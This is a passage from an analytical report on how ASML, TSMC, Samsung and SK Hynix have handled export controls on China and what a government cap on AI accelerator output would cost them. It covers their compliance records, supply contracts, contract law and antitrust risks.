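The two sides disagree about how much harder China would try after a ban. China is already trying, but ASML's huge market share suggests that Chinese toolmakers have had few paying customers to learn from, and a ban would give them plenty. But the EUV ban had been in place for five years when Fouquet said it was keeping China far behind. He could reasonably answer that Chinese chipmakers could use DUV instead during those years, and that DUV is older and easier to copy.

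An output cap that left China out would face the same objection, since Chinese factories could grow while everyone else limited output. The objection would be much weaker if China agreed to the cap.

ASML has a simpler complaint about unclear and conflicting rules. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company can be punished severely if it backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could have to break either American or Chinese rules. A cap agreed by both countries would avoid that conflict.

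### What happened to the Chinese sales

China was ASML's third-largest market in 2021 and 2022 and its second-largest in 2023, according to Fortune. China's share then rose sharply. The figures below come from the Taipei Times (2025), Zhang, and *ASML* (2026) from the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49% |
| All of 2024 | 41% |
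| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| All of 2025 | 33% |
| All of 2026 (ASML's forecast) | about 20% |

China's share of ASML's sales peaked just after the Dutch and American restrictions of 2023. According to heise online, ASML says it was working through a backlog of orders from Chinese customers it had "underserved" before 2022. Chinese companies may also have bought early because they expected stricter rules. The restrictions did not stop China from buying large numbers of older machines.

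Fouquet warned in October 2025 that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 from a very strong 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). Dassen called this a return to "more reasonable business" after a very high cycle. They were forecasting weaker demand, so the fall in China's share isn't a good measure of what the controls cost ASML.

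The decline has not been steady either. Rochefort (2026) reports in *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* that ASML's sales to China were 109% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. Fouquet attributed the strong demand to new Chinese factories. The MATCH Act may have given customers another reason to buy quickly.

Growth elsewhere has more than made up for the decline. ASML sold €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast sales of between €34 billion and €39 billion for the year. Multiplying those totals by China's share gives only a rough estimate of sales to China, because some of the published shares cover machines but not servicing.

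| | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.8 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| Everywhere else | 21.9 | 27.2 to 31.2 |
| Total | 32.7 | 34 to 39 |

On these figures, ASML loses €3 billion to €4 billion of sales in China and gains €5 billion to €9 billion elsewhere. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* reports that ASML has since raised its 2026 forecast, so the gain is probably larger. The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* reports that the company made a record profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, while the Dutch restrictions were in force.

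Much of ASML's growth is in EUV machines for making AI chips. China could not have bought these machines anyway, and its chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. Still, the growth let ASML obey the controls without shrinking.

There is no public record of ASML refusing to follow a restriction. It kept selling during the almost two years between the American pressure of 2021 and the Dutch licence rule of 2023, but nothing shows that it caused the delay. It seems to have sold whatever it lawfully could until each rule took effect and then stopped.

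ASML would therefore probably obey an output cap written into Dutch law, but it might oppose the cap before it passed. ASML has openly opposed the MATCH Act, which IO+ says puts up to $9 billion of its Chinese sales at risk, even though customers in other countries want more machines than it can build. A worldwide cap on accelerators would reduce the AI demand that has made up for lower sales in China.

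## TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix under American export rules

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have argued publicly about export controls much less than ASML has. Like ASML, they have generally stopped selling when a rule required it. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer in 2020 and suspended some Chinese orders as soon as a new American rule took effect in November 2026, but processors it made still reached Huawei through another company. SK Hynix is trying to persuade the American government to let it expand a factory in China.

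### How American law reaches a factory in Hsinchu

The Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply American export law to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, even if the chip contains no American parts. TSMC's factories in Hsinchu and SK Hynix's in Icheon depend on American machines, so their advanced chips can count as products of American technology. The MATCH Act would use the same rule against ASML.

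Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI processor from TSMC. Dutch machines print the circuits, but American machines do some of the work between exposures. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to send it to Shanghai. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) describes the US position that sending it to the designer's subsidiary in Malaysia would also require a licence.

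The United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology in 2020. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added more rules based on the use of American technology and put new limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the rule of this kind that covers advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

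A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. The exporter may ship at most half as many chips there as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Making the chips must not take foundry capacity away from American users. The buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody unauthorised can use the chips remotely.

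A company that ships 800,000 of a chip to American customers could therefore send up to 400,000 to China. To send 500,000, it would need to ship a million to American customers. The rule limits exports to China but doesn't cap output, because the permitted number rises as the company sells more in the United States.

### TSMC chips inside a Huawei accelerator

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the United States tightened its rules in 2020, Fortune (2024) reports. In autumn 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found a TSMC chip inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

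The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. According to TechSpot, Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Both accounts could be true if TSMC delivered the chips to Sophgo without knowing who would use them.

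Jeffrey Kessler called the reports "a huge concern" at the February 2025 hearing on his nomination to oversee US export controls. In April, two people familiar with the Commerce Department's inquiry told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). The department can fine a company up to twice the value of the sales that broke the rules, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million of such sales.

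Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the inquiry would end. As far as is publicly known, the department had neither fined TSMC nor closed the inquiry by early December 2026. C.C. Wei doesn't mention the inquiry or Huawei in his letter to shareholders for 2025. He may have considered the inquiry too minor to include, since a $1 billion fine would be less than a week's profit for TSMC, which earned $55.2 billion that year.

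The Huawei affair shows how hard it is for a foundry to follow a rule about who receives its chips. TSMC knows what it makes, but a customer can lie about where the chips are going. An output cap would be easier to follow in this respect, because Sophgo's order would have counted towards the total whoever ended up with the chips, as long as TSMC recognised them as parts of an AI accelerator.

### The presumption against advanced Chinese chips

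In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made on its 7-nanometre or newer processes to Chinese customers. A general rule for foundries followed in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it acted on requests from the public and wanted to help foundries and packaging companies comply.

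The 2025 rule presumes that any processor made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip, unless someone shows otherwise. The threshold is deliberately broad, since most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre or newer processes. The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption, and BIS closed at least one of them in November 2026. The table compares two designers.

| Way to clear a chip | South Korean designer | Designer based in China or with a Chinese parent |
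|---|---|---|
| The US government has approved the designer | Open | Open in principle, but no mainland Chinese company is on the list |
| The foundry checks the chip itself | Open | Closed |
| An approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Open | Closed |

Since 19 November 2026, a foundry has needed a licence to ship, for example, a phone processor with 20 billion transistors ordered by a Chinese designer. Before then, it could ship the chip without a licence if an approved packaging company confirmed the transistor count.

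A company could have abused the second and third routes by setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and dividing an accelerator into several smaller chips, each with fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS therefore closed both routes, including to designers based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In June two US senators, one from each party, had asked for tighter rules on foundries that serve Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

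TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers had American licences, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that affected designers can generally still use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

The company said publicly only that it was aware of the new rules and would comply with them "as applicable".

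Samsung also told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop until they had licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). Its customers include Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok owner ByteDance. The suspension covers only some of what Samsung makes for them, and nobody has confirmed how much. An industry source expected Washington to license ordinary phone chips, but warned that waiting for the paperwork could seriously disrupt production.

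A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before the new rule, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If that is right, TSMC kept making legal sales to Chinese AI companies until the United States stopped them. ASML did much the same with its DUV machines.

### Memory for Chinese buyers

The limits on HBM in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) took effect in December 2024. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, they can apply to memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. So few companies make HBM that a Chinese accelerator designer that cannot buy it has a serious problem, even if it can get processors from a Chinese foundry.

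How much the export limits cost Samsung and SK Hynix depends on whether other customers buy the memory they can't sell to China. Bernstein estimates the two companies' combined HBM sales at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost two years after the limits began. They could probably have sold more with China included, but the limits clearly didn't make their business collapse.

### American machines in South Korean factories

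Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to equip their memory factories in China. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's factory in Dalian for $9 billion, and took control shortly before the United States restricted equipment sales to advanced factories in China. Washington at first exempted foreign-owned factories, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

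In 2023 the Commerce Department expanded SK Hynix's status as a "validated end user". This effectively let the company bring American equipment into its Chinese factories indefinitely, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. South Korea's presidential office, which had lobbied for Samsung and SK Hynix, announced the decision.

The Trump administration called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it at the end of 2025. When the administration announced the decision that August, neither South Korea's industry ministry nor SK Hynix challenged America's right to make it. The ministry said it had told the US government that the stability of the world's chip supply depended on these factories running smoothly. SK Hynix promised to stay in close contact with both governments and limit the damage to its business.

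The companies now need a new licence every year. Each licence allows certain equipment in limited quantities, but not equipment to upgrade a factory's technology or expand its capacity. SK Hynix received a licence for 2026, and in early November it was still negotiating the one for 2027.

SK Hynix also wants to install machines in an empty cleanroom, a dust-free hall for making chips, at its second Dalian plant. It argues that Washington should allow this because the building already exists. Kessler, who now oversees export controls, has told the company that he doesn't want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand capacity. He has the better argument if the aim is to limit how many chips the plant makes, because the new machines would let it make more.

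Most of the bargaining has been private. Executives from Solidigm, SK Hynix's American storage business, met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026 and drafted several versions of the application. They also went to the Treasury, which would have to waive its own restrictions on investment in China. The Treasury is waiting for the Commerce Department to decide.

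SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm is considering a $45 billion investment in two factories in New York, and says it needs the extra revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes approval for Dalian as a condition of the American investment. But Solidigm said publicly that it was looking at sites around the world and had decided nothing. SK Hynix declined to discuss its equipment licences with Nam.

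Samsung confirmed in October that it was upgrading its Chinese factories and said it was coordinating closely with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are increasing spending on equipment for their Chinese factories through 2027. It isn't clear how this fits with the American refusal to license upgrades. They may be buying machines from other countries, or officials may define an upgrade more narrowly than the companies do.

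These disputes concern NAND, a kind of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. NAND is used in data centre storage, so a cap on accelerators would not directly limit Dalian's output. But the annual licences are the closest any of the three chipmakers has come to operating under a cap, because they restrict how much a factory can grow no matter who buys its products. SK Hynix has left the hall empty while it lobbies for permission to use it and offers an investment in exchange. It might respond to a cap in the same way, obeying the limit while bargaining for a larger share.

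### How officials find out

The US government relies heavily on chipmakers to check their customers. TSMC's new guidance requires staff to look more closely at where a customer operates, who owns it, which company packages its chips and how the chips will be shipped. The checks also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Samsung is one of 24 packaging companies worldwide that the United States trusts to confirm transistor counts in other companies' chips.

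Officials can also ask for records and visit the buyer. A statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) describes how they investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it.

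Neither method caught the Sophgo chips before they reached Huawei. TechInsights, a private company, found the evidence by taking apart a finished product. To enforce an output cap, an inspector could count wafers at the factory, which is simpler than tracking each chip through several owners.

Penalties give companies another reason to check. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, and its South Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over sales to a restricted Chinese company, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The buyer was the foundry SMIC, and Applied Materials must also audit its compliance programme twice, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Germany's Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over sales to Huawei,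 according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026). Claims Journal mentions a similar case against the hard-drive maker Seagate.

| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | about $126 million | $252.5 million | about 200% |
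| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Only the Applied Materials penalty reached the legal maximum. These sums are small beside TSMC's profits, so a fine alone probably wouldn't deter it. Losing access to American technology would be much worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it may add foreign companies involved in evading its new rule to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them. A foundry under either restriction could struggle to get parts and software for its American machines.

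### Obedience when other buyers are waiting

TSMC makes short public promises to comply with American export rules. Samsung presents its work in China as something it coordinates with the American government. SK Hynix has asked Washington for the most but says little about it in public, leaving much of the talking to Solidigm and the South Korean government. Коммерсантъ reports that executives at both South Korean companies openly complain that geopolitical tension harms their business in China, but this is milder than Fouquet's attacks on American motives.

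The companies do not mention danger from AI models in their reported statements on the November rule or the Chinese factories, although BIS gives this danger as a reason for its rule. The agency fears that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and coordinate cyber-espionage.

TSMC's record suggests that it would obey a legally binding cap on its output. It has turned away customers, including a very large one, and it changed its instructions to staff within days of a new rule. The Sophgo affair is a reason to inspect its factories, but it isn't good evidence that TSMC would deliberately cheat.

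TSMC's record under export controls is a poor guide to whether it would accept a cap before the cap became law, because the controls have cost it so little. Its revenue grew by 35.9% in 2025, to $122.4 billion. It shipped 15 million wafers that year, up from 12.9 million the year before, and expected to ship 16 to 17 million in 2026. When TSMC turned away a Chinese order for an advanced chip, another customer usually wanted the production line. HBM has been scarce, so its makers could probably find other buyers too.

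Under a cap, TSMC would have to leave some of that demand unmet and turn away orders from Nvidia. American export controls, by contrast, mostly hurt Chinese companies, some of which compete with Nvidia. By obeying the controls, TSMC keeps its access to American machines and does little harm to its best customers, who are mostly American. Its dealings with Huawei and Sophgo therefore don't show how hard it would fight to avoid turning away Nvidia's orders.

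## Production plans, supply contracts and the price of a cap

All four companies are expanding as fast as they can, and the memory makers have promised much of their future output to particular customers. Export controls disrupted few of these plans, because other customers bought the chips that China couldn't. An output cap would disrupt them, and the cost to each company would depend on what it has already built, what contracts it has signed, and whether it could charge more for fewer chips.

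### Factories under construction

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. C.C. Wei said on the October results call that nearly 20 factories were under construction, according to the Chinese translation in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). Over the next few years TSMC will build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad.

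TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a manufacturing process once it reaches its target. For 3-nanometre chips, however, it is adding factories in Tainan, Arizona and Japan, and it recently decided on another in Tainan for 2028. It also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Wei told investors that TSMC did not want to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could take. He was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, who a month earlier had supported the call to slow AI down.

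TSMC has sent its own staff to check how quickly American data centres are going up and whether they will have enough electricity. Wei's worry about overbuilding seems to have made him check demand more carefully, but it hasn't led him to build less.

Gore-Langton reports that ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. Together, the two increases would bring capacity to 69% above its current level. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML expects even this to fall short of demand in both years and is looking into a further expansion.

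Christophe Fouquet had a commercial reason to promise that ASML would not become a bottleneck. He told shareholders that the biggest threat to the company's position would be late delivery, because customers would then look for other suppliers or technologies. When asked at the same meeting about tighter limits on sales to China, his finance chief, Roger Dassen, answered that the world would still need the capacity, so someone elsewhere would have to build more than planned (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck*). Dassen's reasoning works for an export control but not for a cap, which would forbid the extra building he expected.

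Samsung will invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion in chips, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (Kwon, 2026). The company has begun moving equipment into its first factory in Taylor, Texas, and is considering more factories but has not said where. Its memory lines ran at 100% of capacity in the first nine months of the year.

SK Hynix listed its main projects in a prospectus for American investors, SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026).

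| Project | Cleanroom due to open | Cost, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| First factory at Yongin, phase 1 | Early 2027 | 9.4, building only |
| First factory at Yongin, phases 2 to 6 | End of 2030 | 21.6, building only |
| Packaging plant at Cheongju | End of 2027 | 19.0 |
| Packaging plant in Indiana | Second half of 2028 | 5.9 |

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* says the Yongin factory alone will raise SK Hynix's capacity by roughly 60% by 2030. The analyst expects this expansion, along with that of rivals, to weaken memory makers' pricing power and perhaps push the industry into a downturn. If that forecast is right, a cap might spare SK Hynix some of the losses from a glut.

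SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has talked about much larger sums. At a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, he said that South Korea's announced AI investments came to more than $3 trillion, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang put a new partnership with SK at $500 billion. Chey called Nvidia's expected demand for chips over five years "a little frightening", referring to its size, and said that South Korea must make more memory (Choi, 2026, *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won Says "$3 Trillion Investment May Sound Unfamiliar*). These totals are ambitions, and much of the money may never be spent, so the prospectus is a better guide to what SK Hynix has begun.

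Chey also said, on stage beside Dario Amodei, that Anthropic had asked SK Hynix for supplies to make its own chips (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). Seven weeks later, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay. The two requests are compatible, since Amodei never proposed making fewer chips, but a memory maker could understandably give more weight to the supply request.

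### Memory sold years ahead

A long-term supply agreement is a multi-year contract that reserves part of a chipmaker's future output for one customer. The memory makers signed many in 2026, and the numbers have risen since the summer.

| Company | Agreements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 14, usually for five years | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | 10 signed, 10 under negotiation | 60–70% of capacity in 2030, as a target |
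| Micron | 16, running to 2030 | About $100 billion of minimum revenue from 14 of them |

SK Hynix had about ten agreements when it reported its second-quarter results. The newer figure comes from its October results, which Nam (2026) covers in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Micron's figure comes from 박.

In July, Samsung said it planned to supply 60–70% of its memory capacity under long-term agreements. In October, it explained that this was a goal for 2030 and that it now looked more achievable (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*). So Samsung has not yet committed most of its output, and a cap agreed soon would break fewer supply agreements than one agreed in 2030.

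SK Hynix describes its DRAM (the main working memory in computers) and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (Dong, 2026) reports that this includes volumes still under discussion as well as signed contracts. Customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply.

The contracts are meant to be hard to get out of. SK Hynix's contracts set a price range and require deposits so that customers follow through on their plans. Samsung has called its agreements "binding" but has not explained what makes them binding. The Korea Times (2026) reports that chipmakers and customers discussed advance payments of 30–40% and a yearly floor and ceiling on prices.

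These terms give the customers a reason to fight a cap. A cloud company that has paid a deposit for memory to be delivered in 2028 has planned data centres around it, and would probably complain to its own government if the memory didn't arrive. Signed contracts make the fourteen large buyers a stronger lobby than they would be if they only hoped to place orders.

### What an unfinished factory adds to the cost

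Suppose a factory costs $20 billion to build and will then earn $30 billion over its life, after running costs. If a cap stops the project before work begins, the company loses the $10 billion of profit it expected. If the company has already spent $15 billion, stopping costs it $25 billion, because it needed to spend only another $5 billion to earn the $30 billion.

The loss is smaller if the company can use the factory for something else. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and much of its advanced capacity could make phone processors. SK Hynix could make ordinary server memory instead of HBM. ASML sells machines, so its customers' ability to switch products helps ASML only if they still want more machines.

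SK Hynix has also left itself room to slow its expansion. In October it said it would build the shells of new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and bring in equipment as demand required (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). It also warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or drop announced projects. The company was planning for a market downturn, but building in stages would also let it leave a shell empty if a government gave it enough notice of a cap.

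Losing the money it has already spent would not ruin SK Hynix either. The company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with a total of 55.9 trillion won for all the projects in the prospectus, excluding the equipment for Yongin. The larger loss would be the profit expected from the new factories. A cap set at today's output would allow current sales to continue but would remove most of the growth that investors have paid for.

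### If a government orders the cut

A chipmaker that failed to deliver because of a voluntary cap would have a poor excuse, since customers could say that it chose to break its contracts. A legal order to limit production would give it a better one. Commercial contracts usually have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, and these clauses often name acts of government.

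American sales law also gives sellers some protection when a contract doesn't settle the matter. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, excuses a seller who fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a domestic or foreign government's order. If the order stops only part of the seller's production, the seller must divide the rest among its customers fairly and reasonably. A South Korean order could therefore excuse SK Hynix for failing to deliver under a contract governed by US state law.

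The memory makers have not published their agreements, so outsiders don't know which law governs the agreements or how they cover government orders. A clause that mentions only war and export bans might not cover a limit on production. A customer might argue that the company should have foreseen a cap, now that people discuss limits on AI openly. A company that had lobbied for the order would find it harder to claim that the order was outside its control, which gives an executive who favours a cap another reason to stay quiet.

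Contracts need a separate rule for deposits. If a customer orders $10 billion of memory and pays 30% in advance, the chipmaker holds $3 billion. A 20% cut in deliveries would leave $2 billion of the order unfilled, and a sensible contract would require the chipmaker to return the $600 million paid towards that part. Without such a term, the customer might cancel and demand the whole deposit back.

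SK Hynix warns in its prospectus that shortages could lead governments to pass laws or issue orders affecting "how we manufacture, price, allocate or distribute our products". The warning is about angry buyers who want more memory, and it doesn't mention limiting supply for the sake of safety.

SK Hynix has already accepted a government's terms on output in return for a large acquisition. China approved its purchase of Intel's storage business on the condition that the company keep prices reasonable and maintain its production level for five years from December 2021. The company expected these conditions to limit its price increases there in 2026, and it can ask for a waiver once the five years are up. A cap would instead limit production, although a cap on accelerators wouldn't cover the storage business, which makes NAND.

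### A 20% cut in TSMC's output

TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 68% of that, or about $31.8 billion, came from chips for high-performance computing. If governments ordered TSMC to make 20% fewer of these chips, its revenue could rise or fall, depending on how buyers respond to higher prices.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity people buy by about 0.5%. At an elasticity of 2, it reduces the quantity by about 2%. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, then:

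new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(−1/*e*)

Revenue is price times quantity, so:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(1 − 1/*e*)

A 20% cut leaves 0.8 of the old quantity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent for revenue is −1, so revenue is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and rises by 25%. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so revenue is multiplied by the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, and falls by about 11%.

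| Elasticity | Price | Quarterly revenue from these chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 56% | $39.7 billion | up $7.9 billion |
| 1 | up 25% | $31.8 billion | none |
| 2 | up 12% | $28.4 billion | down $3.4 billion |
| Any, if TSMC keeps its prices | unchanged | $25.4 billion | down $6.4 billion |

Nobody knows the elasticity. Cloud companies are desperate for chips, which suggests it is low. But their budgets are limited. In 2026 the four largest were spending more than 70% of their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on investment, according to *三星电子三季度营业利润首破百万亿韩元* (王, 2026). A buyer that spends a fixed budget whatever the price has an elasticity of exactly 1, so TSMC's revenue from that buyer would stay the same. Over several years the elasticity would probably rise as developers found ways to do more with fewer chips.

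The example also overstates how much of TSMC's business a cap would affect, because high-performance computing includes many products besides accelerators, and the cap would not apply to them. TSMC could also earn some revenue by making other chips on the freed production lines. The calculation assumes that demand stays the same and that no uncapped factory makes up the difference.

It also compares the cap with today's output, although output would grow without a cap. TSMC expects its revenue to rise by about 44% in 2026. If its output of accelerators were due to grow by 40% over some period, a cap at the present level would mean 29% fewer chips than planned. At an elasticity of 2, revenue would be about 15% lower than without the cap.

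### Who would collect the higher price

A cap makes accelerators scarcer, so some company in the supply chain can raise its prices, though not necessarily TSMC. Wei has long described TSMC's pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic, meaning that it doesn't raise prices sharply whenever customers are desperate. If TSMC kept to this under a cap, it would sell fewer chips at the old price. Nvidia could then charge more for each accelerator, or the cloud companies could charge more to rent them out.

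The memory makers have behaved differently. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average, according to Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Its memory revenue for those months was 336 trillion won, about 4.3 times three quarters of the 2025 total. Since prices were 3.7 times as high, the amount of memory sold rose by only about a sixth if the mix of products stayed similar, and nearly all of the extra revenue came from price.

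SK Hynix raised its average DRAM price by more than 20% in the third quarter, and its operating margin reached 80%, compared with 58.7% at TSMC. Some of the difference comes from how the two companies sell. Memory from one maker can often replace memory from another, so prices follow the market, while TSMC manufactures each customer's own design and wants the customer to return with its next one. TSMC's restraint on pricing has limits, however. Wei told investors in October that chips would become more valuable and give TSMC more chances to profit from that value.

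The memory makers have grown rich from scarcity because demand for memory grew faster than supply. A cap on finished accelerators would instead reduce demand for HBM, since TSMC would make fewer accelerators that need it, and the price of HBM could fall. The memory makers would do better from a quota on HBM itself, which would make their own product scarce.

A government cap on the total amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would only loosely limit the number of accelerators, because it would encourage every designer to use less memory in each one. Some customers have already chosen stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12, which SK Hynix explains as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply.

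Long-term contracts would also limit what the memory makers could gain from a quota. If a company has sold half its output under a contract whose price is already at its ceiling, a quota might cut both the contracted and uncontracted halves by 20%. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the uncontracted price would rise by 56% and the contracted price could not rise. Total revenue would then increase by 2.5%, compared with 25% without the contract. With an elasticity of 2, revenue would fall by 15%, compared with 11% without the contract.

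Governments could collect the extra money by auctioning permits to make accelerators. Or they could give the permits to the chipmakers for free, which would in effect pay the companies to accept the cap. A cap at the same number of chips could therefore badly hurt TSMC or enrich it, depending on who gets the money.

### Cutting output alone and cutting it together

Memory makers have cut their output before. When prices collapsed in 2022, SK Hynix announced in October that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and make less of its least profitable memory. Micron said the next month that it would start about 20% fewer wafers. Samsung, the largest of the three, did not announce a cut until April 2023, when its quarterly profit had fallen by about 96%.

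Bank of America compared the AI developers' position in September 2026 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from shared restraint but loses by going first, 박 reports. The comparison fits the memory makers at least as well, because a company that cuts output alone loses sales while its rivals benefit from the higher price. Samsung kept its factories busy while two competitors cut back, and joined them only when its own losses had become severe.

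Competition law forbids chipmakers from solving this problem by agreeing on the cuts together. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Hynix $185 million, according to the Justice Department, and executives from both companies went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating.

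Under American law, a company can legally cut output in response to a rival's cuts if the two have no agreement. Micron, for example, could reduce its production after reading that SK Hynix was doing so. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) reports that federal courts have twice refused to infer a conspiracy from memory makers' parallel production cuts.

A newer case is going less well for the companies. On 25 June 2026 buyers of products containing ordinary DRAM sued SK Hynix and two other memory makers in California. They alleged that the companies had conspired since about October 2022 by coordinating production cuts and moving capacity to HBM. SK Hynix intends to fight the suit. In November a judge refused to dismiss a DRAM price-fixing case against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, comparing the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's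 *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. The judge had only to decide whether collusion was plausible, so the buyers still have to prove it.

The buyers object that memory makers shifted capacity from ordinary products to HBM for AI. A cap on accelerators would free some of that capacity and might lower prices for people who buy phones and laptops, so it may not be simply a loss to the public.

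Given this history, Samsung and SK Hynix could hardly meet to agree on a limit for HBM, even if they sincerely wanted to make AI safer. The American competition regulator has been scornful of similar requests from AI developers, and such a meeting would create evidence that the buyers in California could use against the two companies.

A government order would protect the South Korean companies much better, but an order from Seoul might not settle the matter in American courts. Chinese makers of vitamin C once defended a price-fixing suit in the United States by saying Chinese law required them to coordinate. A trial court ordered them to pay about $147 million in 2013, and an appeals court did not dismiss the case out of respect for Chinese law until 2021. To avoid years of litigation, the South Korean companies would want an order that explicitly set each firm's limit, and preferably an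 exemption from Congress as well.

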